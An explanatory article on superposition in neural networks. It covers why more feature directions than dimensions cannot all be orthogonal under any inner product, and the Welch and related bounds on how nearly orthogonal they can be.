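# Superposition and why a network's feature directions cannot all be orthogonal

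## What is a feature direction, and what is an inner product?

A feature direction is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal activity that corresponds to one property of the input, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, use feature directions to detect what a model represents and to change how it behaves. Networks seem to represent many more properties than a layer has dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap, a condition researchers call superposition. The angle between two directions measures how much they overlap, and that angle depends on the inner product, which is the rule for measuring lengths and angles.

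### Features as directions

A network processes its input in layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of d numbers called the activation vector, h. We can think of h as an arrow in a space of d dimensions. In a language model, which is a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, d is usually in the thousands.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, whose value the network represents. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives as examples whether a text is a question, whether its sentiment is positive and whether a number should come next. The definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which much of the current work builds on, offers three working definitions and leans towards one without committing to it.

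The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that activation vectors are sums of feature directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_n a_n

Here n is the number of features and z_i is the value of feature i on the given input. The vector a_i, the writing direction of feature i, is what the feature adds to h per unit of its value.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents two features: how much a text is about cats and how happy it is. Let a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (1, 1). A text with a cat value of 2 and a happiness value of 1 produces h = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1).

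The idea comes partly from work on word vectors, the lists of numbers by which a network represents single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if gender were one fixed step. Elhage and colleagues also support the idea by pointing out that most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step. The features themselves may be very complicated functions of the text, since only the step from feature values to h has to be linear.

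Researchers have not settled how widely the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle, which lies in a plane rather than along a line. The weak version is very hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

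### Writing a feature and reading it

Reading a feature's value from h uses a different vector from the one that writes it into h. This reading direction, b_i, is the vector whose dot product with h estimates z_i. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. In the two-dimensional layer above, the dot product of b_cat = (1, −1) with h = (3, 1) is 3 − 1 = 2, the correct cat value. Likewise, b_happy = (0, 1) gives the correct happy value, 1.

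These vectors work because b_cat has a dot product of 1 with a_cat and 0 with a_happy, while b_happy has a dot product of 1 with a_happy and 0 with a_cat. Reading the cat value with the writing direction a_cat instead would give 3. The extra 1 is interference, the part of a feature's reading that comes from other active features, in this case the text's happiness.

Garg and colleagues base their whole analysis on this difference. They split the hypothesis into the claim that features are linearly written and the further claim that they are linearly readable. Accurate reading requires each b_i to have a dot product near zero with the writing directions of the other features, but the writing directions can overlap a good deal with one another, as a_cat and a_happy do.

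A linear probe is a reading direction that researchers fit to labelled examples. The result depends heavily on the label. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear probes distinguished black discs from white with only 62–75% accuracy but reached 99% when the discs were labelled "mine" or "yours". A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Lee and colleagues argue that showing this requires intervening on the representation and seeing the output change.

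The usual intervention is steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. This requires a writing direction. Adding a_happy to the example gives (4, 2), which reads as cat 2, happiness 2. Adding the reading direction b_happy instead gives (3, 2), which reads as cat 1, happiness 2, so the text has become happier but also less about cats.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions, without anyone naming the features beforehand. Its encoder weights read features and its decoder weights write them, so it holds both kinds of vector. Garg and colleagues note some confusion in the field over which set contains the "true" feature vectors. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a feature has one vector of each kind. Anthropic has also used sparse autoencoder features in practice,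 in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

### An inner product is a choice

The dot product is one way of measuring lengths and angles, and there are infinitely many others. An inner product is a rule that assigns to any two vectors u and v the number u^T M v, where M is a positive definite matrix. In two dimensions, if M has rows (r, s) and (s, t), the rule works out as

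u^T M v = r u_1 v_1 + s (u_1 v_2 + u_2 v_1) + t u_2 v_2

The length of u is the square root of u^T M u. The cosine of the angle between u and v is u^T M v divided by the product of their lengths, and the two vectors are orthogonal when u^T M v = 0. "Positive definite" means that M is symmetric and that u^T M u is positive for every nonzero u, so every nonzero vector has a positive length. If M is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the inner product is the dot product and the angles are the usual geometric ones.

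Now take M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The same vectors stand at different angles:

| Pair of vectors | Dot product | Inner product under M |
|---|---|---|
| a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (1, 1) | 1 (angle of 45°) | 0 (right angle) |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 (right angle) | −1 (angle of 135°) |

Both columns are equally valid mathematically. Using M is the same as replacing each vector (x, y) with (x − y, y), which shears the plane sideways, and then taking ordinary dot products. The replacement turns a_cat into (1, 0) and a_happy into (0, 1).

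Multiplying by this M also turns a_cat into (1, −1), which is b_cat, and a_happy into (0, 1), which is b_happy. This happens because the dot product of M a_i with a_j is a_i^T M a_j. If M makes the writing directions orthogonal and of length 1, that product is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so M a_i responds only to feature i.

Without some M, there is no principled way to convert between reading and writing directions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that probes and steering vectors are both stored as lists of d numbers but behave differently when the coordinates change. If an invertible matrix A turns h into Ah, a writing direction a becomes Aa. A reading direction b must become the inverse transpose of A times b to keep its readings the same. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule that turns reading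 directions into writing directions consistently under every such change is the one that sends everything to zero. An inner product supplies a useful rule, but that rule is consistent only under coordinate changes that preserve the inner product.

Interpretability researchers make the same choice implicitly when they compare two feature directions by the cosine between them or project one onto another. Both operations require an inner product, as Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They also argue that training a language model does not single out one inner product. The statement "these two features are orthogonal" is therefore incomplete unless M is specified.

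A suitable M can always make two feature directions in a plane orthogonal, but no M can make three mutually orthogonal, because a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions under any inner product.

### Superposition, rotated neurons and sparsity

Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, using directions that overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally with two conditions. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero dot product with at least one other direction in the set, and some decoder, meaning any procedure that takes h and returns estimates of the feature values, must recover every feature to within a stated error. Even a pair like cat and happy can satisfy both conditions. The number of features still matters, because a change of M removed the overlap in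 that pair, but no change of M can remove all overlap from a set in which n exceeds d.

People often introduce superposition through neurons, which can be misleading. A neuron in this literature is one coordinate of h, in a layer where the individual coordinates are special, typically because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition would produce such neurons, but they can also arise without it.

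*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features in two dimensions. If the first feature lies along (1, 0) and the second along (0, 1), each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves them to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron now rises with the first feature and falls with the second, while the second neuron rises with both, so both neurons are polysemantic. Yet the dot product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Each feature can still be read along its own direction without interference, and rotating back restores the original arrangement without loss. The features lie off the neuron axes, but they are not in superposition.

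In some parts of a network, the axes have no meaning. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings. If you multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix and multiply the weights that follow by its inverse, the coordinates change but the model's outputs stay exactly the same.

True superposition causes interference, which is tolerable because of sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input. A given sentence, for example, covers very few of the possible topics. Theorists usually write k for the number of features active at once and assume that k is far smaller than n.

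Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature has the value 0 or 1, and their writing directions are 1 and −1, so h = z_1 − z_2. The decoder classifies the first feature as active when h is positive and the second as active when h is negative. This is correct whenever at most one feature is active. When both are active, they cancel, h is 0, and the decoder wrongly classifies both as inactive. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, this error occurs on one input in ten thousand. If each were active half the time, it would occur on a quarter of all inputs, and the arrangement would be of little use. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained learned opposed pairs like this once their features were sparse enough.

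### Why the question comes up for goals

Researchers have begun to describe a model's character, values and aims as directions, which raises the question of how well these can be separated from other directions in the same space. *Persona vectors* (2025) identified directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and Anthropic has since linked Assistant-like behaviour in several open-weights models to "one particular direction". In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values, including patriotism, equality and curiosity, and steered six language models along the probes' own vectors. Their method assumes that feature directions are nearly orthogonal and that the direction used to read a value can also be used to write it, an assumption that fails in the cat and happy example. The steering did shift the models' decisions, but even a shift of the expected kind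 does not establish that the vector moved only the intended value. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) make a narrower claim. They summed the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, just before a model began the next step of a coding task. Transplanting the resulting vector into a program in another language triggered the same operation in up to 96% of cases. That vector carries a sub-goal at one moment, along with whatever else those heads were writing. The claim that a model's goal *is* a direction is considerably stronger, because it requires one direction that belongs to the goal and can be separated from the features that overlap with it.

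## Why can no inner product make all the features orthogonal?

Suppose a layer has d dimensions and n features, with n greater than d, and the writing directions a_1, …, a_n are all nonzero. Then under every inner product, at least one pair of these directions is not orthogonal. There are two short proofs. One shows which property of inner products prevents the directions from all being orthogonal, and the other shows what stays fixed when M changes.

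### Orthogonal directions are linearly independent

Vectors are linearly independent if the equation

c_1 a_1 + c_2 a_2 + … + c_n a_n = 0

holds only when every coefficient c_i is zero. At most d vectors in a d-dimensional space can be independent. The equation is really d equations, one per coordinate, in n unknowns, and a system of this kind with more unknowns than equations always has a solution other than all zeros.

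Now suppose some M made all n directions orthogonal. Take any coefficients that satisfy the equation, and take the inner product of both sides with a_j. Orthogonality removes every term except one, leaving

c_j (a_j^T M a_j) = 0

Because M is positive definite and a_j is nonzero, a_j^T M a_j is positive, so c_j must be zero. This holds for every j, so the n directions would be linearly independent, which is impossible when n exceeds d.

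Dummit (2022), in *Linear Algebra (part 3)*, proves the independence step this way for any inner product. LibreTexts' *Orthonormal bases* instead uses the fact that the squared length of a sum of orthogonal vectors is the sum of their squared lengths, which cannot be zero when the vectors are nonzero. Both proofs require only that M give every nonzero vector a positive length.

### The Gram matrix has too low a rank

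The n feature directions form the columns of a matrix A with d rows. Their Gram matrix, G = A^T M A, is the n-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is a_i^T M a_j. If all the directions were orthogonal, G would have positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank, the number of linearly independent columns, would be n. But the rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of any factor, and A has only d rows, so the rank of G is at most d for any M.

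This version also shows that the same combinations of feature values cancel under every inner product. If a list of feature values c cancels out, so that Ac = 0, then Gc = 0. Conversely, if Gc = 0, then (Ac)^T M (Ac) = 0, so Ac = 0 because M is positive definite.

Elhage and colleagues define a linear representation as exhibiting superposition when the Gram matrix A^T A is not invertible, which means that some nonzero combination of feature values produces the zero vector. The cat and happy directions do not meet this definition because their Gram matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), is invertible, although they can count as superposed under Prieto and colleagues' definition.

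### When a suitable M does exist

Conversely, for any d or fewer linearly independent directions, some M makes them all orthogonal. If there are fewer than d, we can add independent vectors until there are d. Every vector in the space then has unique coordinates with respect to these d vectors. We can define the inner product of two vectors as the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates, as the textbook chapter *Inner Product Spaces* does. Each of the d vectors has one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so they are orthogonal and have length 1. If B is the matrix with these vectors as columns, this inner product has M = (B^−1)^T B^−1. For cat and happy, this gives the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) that made them orthogonal earlier.

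An inner product can therefore make all the feature directions orthogonal if and only if they are linearly independent. Two opposed directions, such as (2, 5) and (−2, −5), have a cosine of −1 under every M. Three directions that lie in one plane can never be mutually orthogonal, even in a layer with thousands of dimensions. Having more features than dimensions guarantees that the directions are linearly dependent. The same limit applies to the causal inner product of Park and colleagues, which makes two concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently. It cannot exist if more than d concepts can all vary independently of one another.

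### Three directions in a plane

The vectors a_1 = (1, 0), a_2 = (1/2, √3/2) and a_3 = a_2 − a_1 = (−1/2, √3/2) point at 0°, 60° and 120°, so under the dot product every pair has a cosine of 1/2 or −1/2.

Using the construction above on a_1 and a_2 gives the matrix M with rows (1, −1/√3) and (−1/√3, 5/3). Under M, a_1 and a_2 are orthogonal and have length 1. The third direction then follows from a_3 = a_2 − a_1:

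- its inner product with a_1 is 0 − 1 = −1
- its inner product with a_2 is 1 − 0 = 1
- its squared length is 1 + 1 = 2

Dividing by the lengths gives cosines of −1/√2 and 1/√2, or about −0.71 and 0.71. Reversing the sign of the two off-diagonal entries gives another inner product, M′, which makes a_1 and a_3 orthogonal instead.

| Pair | Cosine, dot product | Cosine under M | Cosine under M′ |
|---|---|---|---|
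| a_1 and a_2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| a_1 and a_3 | −0.5 | −0.71 | 0 |
| a_2 and a_3 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

No other M does better, because at most one pair can be orthogonal at a time. Let p and q be the squared lengths of a_1 and a_2, and let s be their inner product. Since a_3 = a_2 − a_1, the inner products of a_1 with a_2, a_1 with a_3, and a_2 with a_3 are s, s − p and q − s. If two pairs were orthogonal, the vector they share would be orthogonal to both of the others. For a_1, this requires s = 0 and s = p, so p = 0. For a_2, it requires s = 0 and s = q, so q = 0. For a_3, it requires s = p and s = q, so its squared length, p + q − 2s, is 0. All three cases are impossible because the vectors are nonzero and so have positive squared lengths.

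In this example, removing one overlap raised the sum of the squared cosines from 0.75 under the dot product to 1 under M. The minimum possible value of this sum depends on n and d, and the evenly spaced arrangement reaches it.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) generalizes the shear that made cat and happy orthogonal. Applying an invertible matrix D to every vector and then taking dot products is the same as using the inner product defined by M = D^T D, and every positive definite M has this form. Such a change of coordinates can change angles, but a_1 − a_2 + a_3 = 0 remains true.

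Cain also tested how far such a change can move angles when the next layer's weights compensate for it, so that the network's predictions stay the same. The cosine between two inputs' activation vectors moved by an average of 0.13 in a small digit classifier and 0.05 in a small image classifier. The test didn't measure feature directions, but the algebra is the same for them.

### Giving some features zero length

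The proofs need every feature to have a positive length. A degenerate form, which is like an inner product except that some nonzero vectors have length zero, can make all the features orthogonal only by giving some of them length zero. For example, the form u_1 v_1 in the plane ignores the second coordinate. Under it, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are all orthogonal, but the last two have length zero. Their angle with any vector is undefined, since the cosine would be 0 divided by 0. They also cannot be read with M, because M a_i is the zero vector for each of them, so the reading is zero on every input.

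Even if we allow degenerate forms, the only one that makes all n directions orthogonal is, for most sets of directions, the form that assigns zero to every pair of vectors. Suppose that any d of the n directions are linearly independent, as is typical when nothing constrains them. A degenerate form of rank r, with r at least 1, gives positive length to at most r mutually orthogonal features. The rest must lie in the subspace where the form is zero, which has d − r dimensions and so contains at most d − r of the directions. At most d features can therefore be mutually orthogonal, which is fewer than n.

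A network can similarly avoid overlap by not representing some features. Elhage and colleagues trained a small model to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the model gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other three.

A very short feature vector can overlap with others even though its dot products with them are tiny. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) considers the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.000001, 0.000001). The third has a dot product of one millionth with each of the others, but its cosine with each is 0.71. The paper scores how far a feature has a dimension to itself by dividing its squared length by the sum of its squared dot products with all the features, including itself. The tiny feature scores 1, the same as a feature with its own dimension, so the paper checks lengths separately.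 Shi and colleagues give a version with the fourth power of the length as the numerator, which is the better measure here. It gives the tiny feature a score of about two trillionths, and its scores can never add up to more than the number of dimensions.

### Choosing a different inner product for each input

Because features are sparse, the few that are active on a given input may well have linearly independent directions. If they do, the converse implies that some M makes them orthogonal. Cain makes the related point that recovering the active features depends on the Gram matrix being close to diagonal for those features, and that the other entries matter less.

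Choosing M requires knowing which features are active, which is usually what the reading was supposed to find out. In the example, suppose h = (1/2, √3/2), which equals both a_2 and a_1 + a_3. M, which suits features 1 and 2, gives them readings of 0 and 1. M′, which suits features 1 and 3, gives them readings of 1 and 1. Both results are consistent with h, and no inner product can determine which is correct. That requires a further assumption, for instance that the explanation with fewer active features is correct.

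With 1,000 features and 10 active at once, there are also about 2.6 × 10^23 possible subsets. Once M varies, the angle between two features is no longer fixed, so a statement such as "these two features are nearly orthogonal" holds only for inputs that share an M.

### Moving the activations into a larger space

Mapping h linearly into a space with n dimensions does not make the features orthogonal, even though that space has room for n orthogonal directions. A linear map L sends a_1 − a_2 + a_3 = 0 to L a_1 − L a_2 + L a_3 = 0, so the images are still dependent. Taking the dot product in the larger space is the same as using M = L^T L in the original one.

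A nonlinear map can make the features orthogonal, within limits. Reversing a_2 in the example gives three directions 120° apart, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues work through for features whose values are never negative. The map takes the dot product of h with each direction and replaces negative results with zero. If only one feature is active, with value t, the three dot products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The output is then t for that feature and 0 for the others, so each feature has its own axis in three dimensions.

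The map is not additive. If two features are active with value 1, the output is 1/2 for each instead of 1. If all three are equally active, h is zero, and the output is the same as for an input with no active features. Adding vectors in the layer, which steering relies on, therefore no longer corresponds to adding them in the larger space. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder is typically a map of this type, so having a separate output coordinate for each feature does not imply anything about the angles between features inside the model.

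Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network with superposition is noisily simulating a larger, sparser network. In the imagined network, each feature could have its own neuron without interfering with the others. The real network has only d dimensions, and interference between features is the noise in the simulation.

Using separate reading and writing directions does not avoid interference either. Reading every feature without interference on all possible inputs would require each b_i to have a dot product of 1 with a_i and 0 with every other writing direction. The n-by-n table of these dot products would then have rank n. Shi and colleagues note that its rank is also at most d, for the same reason as before.

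### What the result leaves open

The theorem guarantees one overlapping pair among any d + 1 features, and there may be few or no others. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, 1,000 features can be mutually orthogonal while one more points directly opposite to one of them, so only one of the 500,500 pairs overlaps. Elhage and colleagues' five-feature model learned a similar arrangement at 80% sparsity. It stored four features as two opposed pairs and dropped the fifth, so only two of the six pairs among the stored features overlapped.

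Shi and colleagues note that having more directions than dimensions does not ensure that every feature overlaps with another. One feature can have a dimension to itself while all the others share the remaining d − 1. Some M can make a chosen feature orthogonal to all the others if and only if its direction is not a linear combination of theirs.

Finally, overlapping features may still be recoverable. In the three-direction example, no decoder can distinguish features 1 and 3 together from feature 2 alone, because both produce the same h. But if only one feature is ever active at a time, h lies on one of three lines, and the line identifies the feature. Even a linear reading can be exact if the feature values are related in the right way. For example, if feature 3 always has the same value as feature 2, then h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 (a_2 + a_3) = (z_1, √3 z_2), and the two coordinates of h determine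 all three values, although the directions overlap as much as before.

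## How close to orthogonal can the directions be?

More than d directions in d dimensions cannot all be orthogonal, but every pair can be close to orthogonal. The total overlap across all pairs and the overlap of the worst pair both have lower limits. To derive these limits, we scale every direction to length 1. This leaves the angles unchanged and makes the dot product of two directions equal to the cosine of the angle between them.

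### The minimum total overlap

Let the unit vectors a_1, …, a_n be the columns of A, and let G = A^T A be their Gram matrix. Every diagonal entry of G is 1, so its trace is n. Its rank is at most d.

The trace of a matrix is also the sum of its eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors that it does not turn. None of G's eigenvalues are negative, and at most d are nonzero, so G has at most d positive eigenvalues, and they add up to n. The sum of their squares is smallest when there are d of them and each equals n/d, so it is at least d × (n/d)² = n²/d.

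For a symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squares of all the entries. The diagonal of G contributes n to that sum, and the rest comes from the overlaps:

sum over i ≠ j of (a_i · a_j)² ≥ n²/d − n = n(n − d)/d

This sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. For three directions in a plane, it is at least 1.5, or 0.75 if we count each pair once. The evenly spaced directions from earlier reach this minimum.

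With a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosines between one direction and all the others must add up to at least 243 on average. By comparison, the squared cosine of a direction with itself is 1. The sum is large because there are so many other directions, even though each overlap can be tiny.

### The Welch bound

There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the average squared cosine is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The largest value in a list is never below the average. The coherence μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the set, therefore satisfies

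μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1)))

This is the Welch bound, named after Lloyd Welch, who published it in 1974 for use in communications engineering. In 4,096 dimensions it gives the following values:

| Number of directions | Coherence is at least |
|---|---|
| 4,097 | 0.0002 |
| 8,192 | 0.0110 |
| 100,000 | 0.0153 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0156 |

A cosine of 0.0156 corresponds to an angle of about 89.1°. As we add directions, the bound rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1/√d, which is 1/64, or 0.015625, here.

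Changing the inner product does not weaken either bound. The angles between the a_i under M are the ordinary angles between the vectors M^(1/2) a_i, where M^(1/2) is the positive definite square root of M. These are still n vectors in d dimensions, so both bounds apply once we rescale them to length 1. Changing M can move overlap from one pair to another, or reduce a total that was above the minimum, but it cannot take the total below n(n − d)/d.

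Using separate directions b_i to read the features does not help either. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove that if b_i · a_i = 1 for every feature, the squares of the products b_i · a_j with i ≠ j add up to at least n(n − d)/d. Their proof is similar to the one above and uses the trace and rank of the matrix of these products.

Without the condition b_i · a_i = 1, we could make interference look small just by shrinking the vectors b_i. Suppose three directions lie at 120° to each other in a plane, and we read each with a scaled-down copy of itself, one scaled by 1/10 and the other two by 1/20. No feature then adds more than 1/20 to another's reading. But each feature's own reading has shrunk by the same factor as the interference in it, so the interference is still 1/2 relative to that reading.

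### Arrangements that meet the bounds

The total overlap is smallest when all d nonzero eigenvalues equal n/d, or equivalently when A A^T = (n/d) I, where I is the identity matrix. Unit vectors with this property form a tight frame. They cover the space evenly, in the sense that for any unit vector u, the squared cosines between u and the n directions add up to n/d.

To meet the Welch bound, a set of directions must also have the same absolute cosine between every pair, because the largest squared cosine must equal the average. Strohmer and Heath show in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* that the sets that meet the bound are exactly the equiangular tight frames.

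Three directions 120° apart, pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle, are the simplest example in a plane. The absolute cosine between any two of them is 1/2, which equals the Welch bound for n = 3 and d = 2. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to fit red, green and blue into two dimensions.

Five vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon reach the bound on the total but not the Welch bound on coherence. Each vector has a cosine of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. The squared cosines add up to 1.5 per vector and 7.5 overall, which equals the bound of 5 × 3/2. The coherence is 0.81, while the Welch bound is 0.61. Five directions in a plane cannot have a coherence below 0.81, because five lines through a point cannot all be more than 36° apart.

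The pentagon misses the Welch bound because five vectors are too many for a plane. Strohmer and Heath give d(d + 1)/2 as the largest possible size of an equiangular tight frame of real vectors, which is 3 in a plane and about 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions. Smaller sets do not always meet the bound either. For five vectors in three dimensions, the bound is 1/√6, or 0.41, but the best achievable coherence is 1/√5, or 0.45. Six vectors along the diagonals of an icosahedron also achieve 0.45, so removing one of them does not allow a lower coherence. A set of d + 1 vectors can always meet the bound by pointing to the corners of a regular simplex, the d-dimensional version of a triangle.

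A set of directions can have the lowest possible total overlap and still include pairs that overlap completely. Borobia and colleagues give the example of several copies of the same d orthogonal directions. Together the copies form a tight frame, so their total overlap is minimal, but some features share a direction and no decoder can tell them apart.

### Random directions are nearly orthogonal

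It takes no careful arrangement to get close to these limits. Suppose we choose every entry of every vector by a coin flip, as either 1/√d or −1/√d. Each vector then has length 1, and the dot product of two of them is

a_i · a_j = (X_1 + X_2 + … + X_d)/d

where each X is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel. On average the dot product is 0 and its square is 1/d, so a typical cosine in 4,096 dimensions is about 1/64. For a million directions, the expected total overlap is only 0.4% above the minimum.

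The worst pair among many will be further from orthogonal, but not by much. Garg and colleagues give the standard proof, which has two steps. One is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a sum of independent terms strays far from its average. For any positive t, the average of e^(tX) is (e^t + e^(−t))/2, which is at most e^(t²/2). Because the X's are independent, the average of e^(t(X_1 + … + X_d)) is at most e^(dt²/2). Whenever the sum reaches μd, this exponential is at least e^(tμd), so that can happen with a probability of at most e^(dt²/2 − tμd). Setting t = μ makes this e^(−dμ²/2). Negative sums are equally likely, so

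P(|a_i · a_j| ≥ μ) ≤ 2e^(−dμ²/2)

The other step is the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their chances. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the chance that at least one pair has an absolute cosine of μ or more is less than n² e^(−dμ²/2). If n is at most e^(dμ²/4), this bound is at most 1, so the chance of such a pair is less than 1 and some sequence of coin flips must produce a set without one. Therefore, at least e^(dμ²/4) directions, rounded down to a whole number, fit in d dimensions with coherence below μ.

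For d = 4,096, this guarantees about 28,000 directions with coherence below 0.1, a million with coherence below 0.117, and about 6 × 10^17 with coherence below 0.2.

People often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for this result. Its usual form states that a linear map can send any k points into a little over 8 ln(k)/ε² dimensions while keeping the squared distances between them within a factor of 1 ± ε. Preserving distances this way is a stronger property than near-orthogonality, and the lemma guarantees far fewer directions. Luisto (2025) calculates in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* that for 768 dimensions and a tolerance of 1/3, the lemma directly guarantees only 13 directions. The coin-flip argument guarantees about 1.8 billion.

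The coin-flip argument gives a weak lower bound when the tolerance is small. In 4,096 dimensions, for any tolerance below about 0.09, it guarantees fewer directions than the 4,096 coordinate axes already provide. In 768 dimensions, at a tolerance of 0.1, it guarantees only six. Luisto reports that numerical searches in that case find between a thousand and a hundred thousand.

### Why the tolerance matters so much

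The number of directions that the coin-flip argument guarantees grows exponentially with the square of the tolerance μ. Doubling μ therefore raises the number to its fourth power, from 28,000 to 6 × 10^17.

For tolerances below 1/√d, there is no exponential growth at all. Solving the Welch bound for n gives

n ≤ d(1 − μ²)/(1 − dμ²)

In 4,096 dimensions, at most 6,936 directions can have a coherence of 0.01, and at most 52,233 can have a coherence of 0.015. At a coherence of 1/64, the denominator in the formula reaches zero, and the formula no longer limits the number of directions.

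The number of directions that can fit jumps when their coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two of them, is allowed to reach 1/√d. A vector whose entries all equal 1/√d has a cosine of 1/√d with every coordinate axis. The same idea gives many more directions when d is a power of 4, as 4,096 is. There are then d/2 + 1 sets of d mutually orthogonal directions, and any two directions from different sets have an absolute cosine of exactly 1/√d. For d = 4,096, this gives 8,392,704 directions with a coherence of 1/64. A million directions can therefore be almost as close to orthogonal as the Welch bound allows, though a million random directions are not. A set of more than d(d + 1)/2 directions cannot have a coherence below 1/√d, and *On the rigidity of geometric and spectral properties of Grassmannian frames* (2016) notes that a set of more than (d + 2)(d − 1) must have a coherence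 above 1/√d.

For tolerances above 1/√d, the Welch bound sets no limit on the number of directions. Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, supplies one. Suppose an n-by-n matrix has ones on the diagonal and no other entry larger than μ in absolute value, with μ between 1/√n and 1/2. Then its rank is at least

c log n / (μ² log(1/μ))

for some fixed positive constant c. A Gram matrix has rank at most d, so n can be at most e^(C d μ² log(1/μ)), where C = 1/c.

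The proof shrinks the overlaps by raising every entry of the Gram matrix to the power k, which leaves the diagonal entries at 1 and reduces each overlap to at most μ^k. For a large enough k, the overlaps are so small that the new matrix must have a high rank, by the trace argument from the start of this section. But each row of the new matrix is a linear combination of k-fold entrywise products of at most d basis rows, so the matrix's rank cannot exceed the number of such products, (d + k − 1)!/(k!(d − 1)!). This limits n, because the lower bound on the rank from the trace argument cannot exceed this upper bound.

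Alon's limit and the coin-flip guarantee agree except for the constant and the factor log(1/μ) in the exponent. For a fixed tolerance, the largest possible number of directions therefore grows exponentially with d, and no faster. The two bounds can still be very far apart in value. In 4,096 dimensions with a tolerance of 0.1, Alon's argument gives a limit of about 10^220 directions. A simpler limit, based on how many separate patches fit on the surface of a sphere, is even looser. Luisto calculates that in 768 dimensions it would allow about 10^116 exactly orthogonal directions, when the true maximum is 768.

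### What near-orthogonality is evidence of

In a 4,096-dimensional layer, two directions chosen uniformly at random are usually close to orthogonal. If two feature directions have a cosine of 0.02, that is weak evidence that the model has learned to keep the features apart, since about one random pair in five is at least this far from orthogonal. A cosine of 0.2 is strong evidence that the directions are related, because the chance that a random pair overlaps this much is less than one in 10^35.

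The vectors in real models often overlap more than random vectors would. Luisto measured the cosines between token embeddings, the vectors that represent words and parts of words. The average was positive in all 13 models, ranging from 0.02 in RoBERTa-base to 0.53 in DistilBERT. In GPT-2 it was 0.27, whereas cosines between random vectors would typically be about 0.04 above or below zero. Token embeddings are not single features, and Luisto suggests that most are combinations of more basic directions, so the features themselves could still be nearly orthogonal.

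Borobia and colleagues tested sets of directions that are closer to features. Since some overlap is unavoidable, they asked how much more interference a set causes than the minimum, assuming that the reader uses the best possible reading directions. The answer depends on a number called leverage. The leverage of feature i is

h_i = a_i^T (A A^T)^(−1) a_i

Feature i's leverage h_i lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the features add up to d, so h_i is roughly feature i's share of a dimension. The smallest possible sum of squared interference in feature i's reading is 1/h_i − 1. The sum of these minimums over all the features, divided by n(n − d)/d, equals 1 when every feature has the same leverage and is larger otherwise. The choice of inner product affects this ratio only through scaling the directions to length 1, because leverage does not change under an invertible change of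 coordinates applied to all the vectors.

They computed the ratio for 40 published weight matrices, 24 of them sparse autoencoder decoders and 16 from a small language model, LFM2.5-350M. The layers had between 576 and 4,096 dimensions, with 4.5 to 85.3 directions per dimension. For comparison, they drew seven sets of random directions with matching shapes.

| Set of directions | Ratio to the minimum |
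|---|---|
| Random directions (7 sets) | 1.0000–1.0005 |
| Published matrices (40) | 1.0055–1.2018 |
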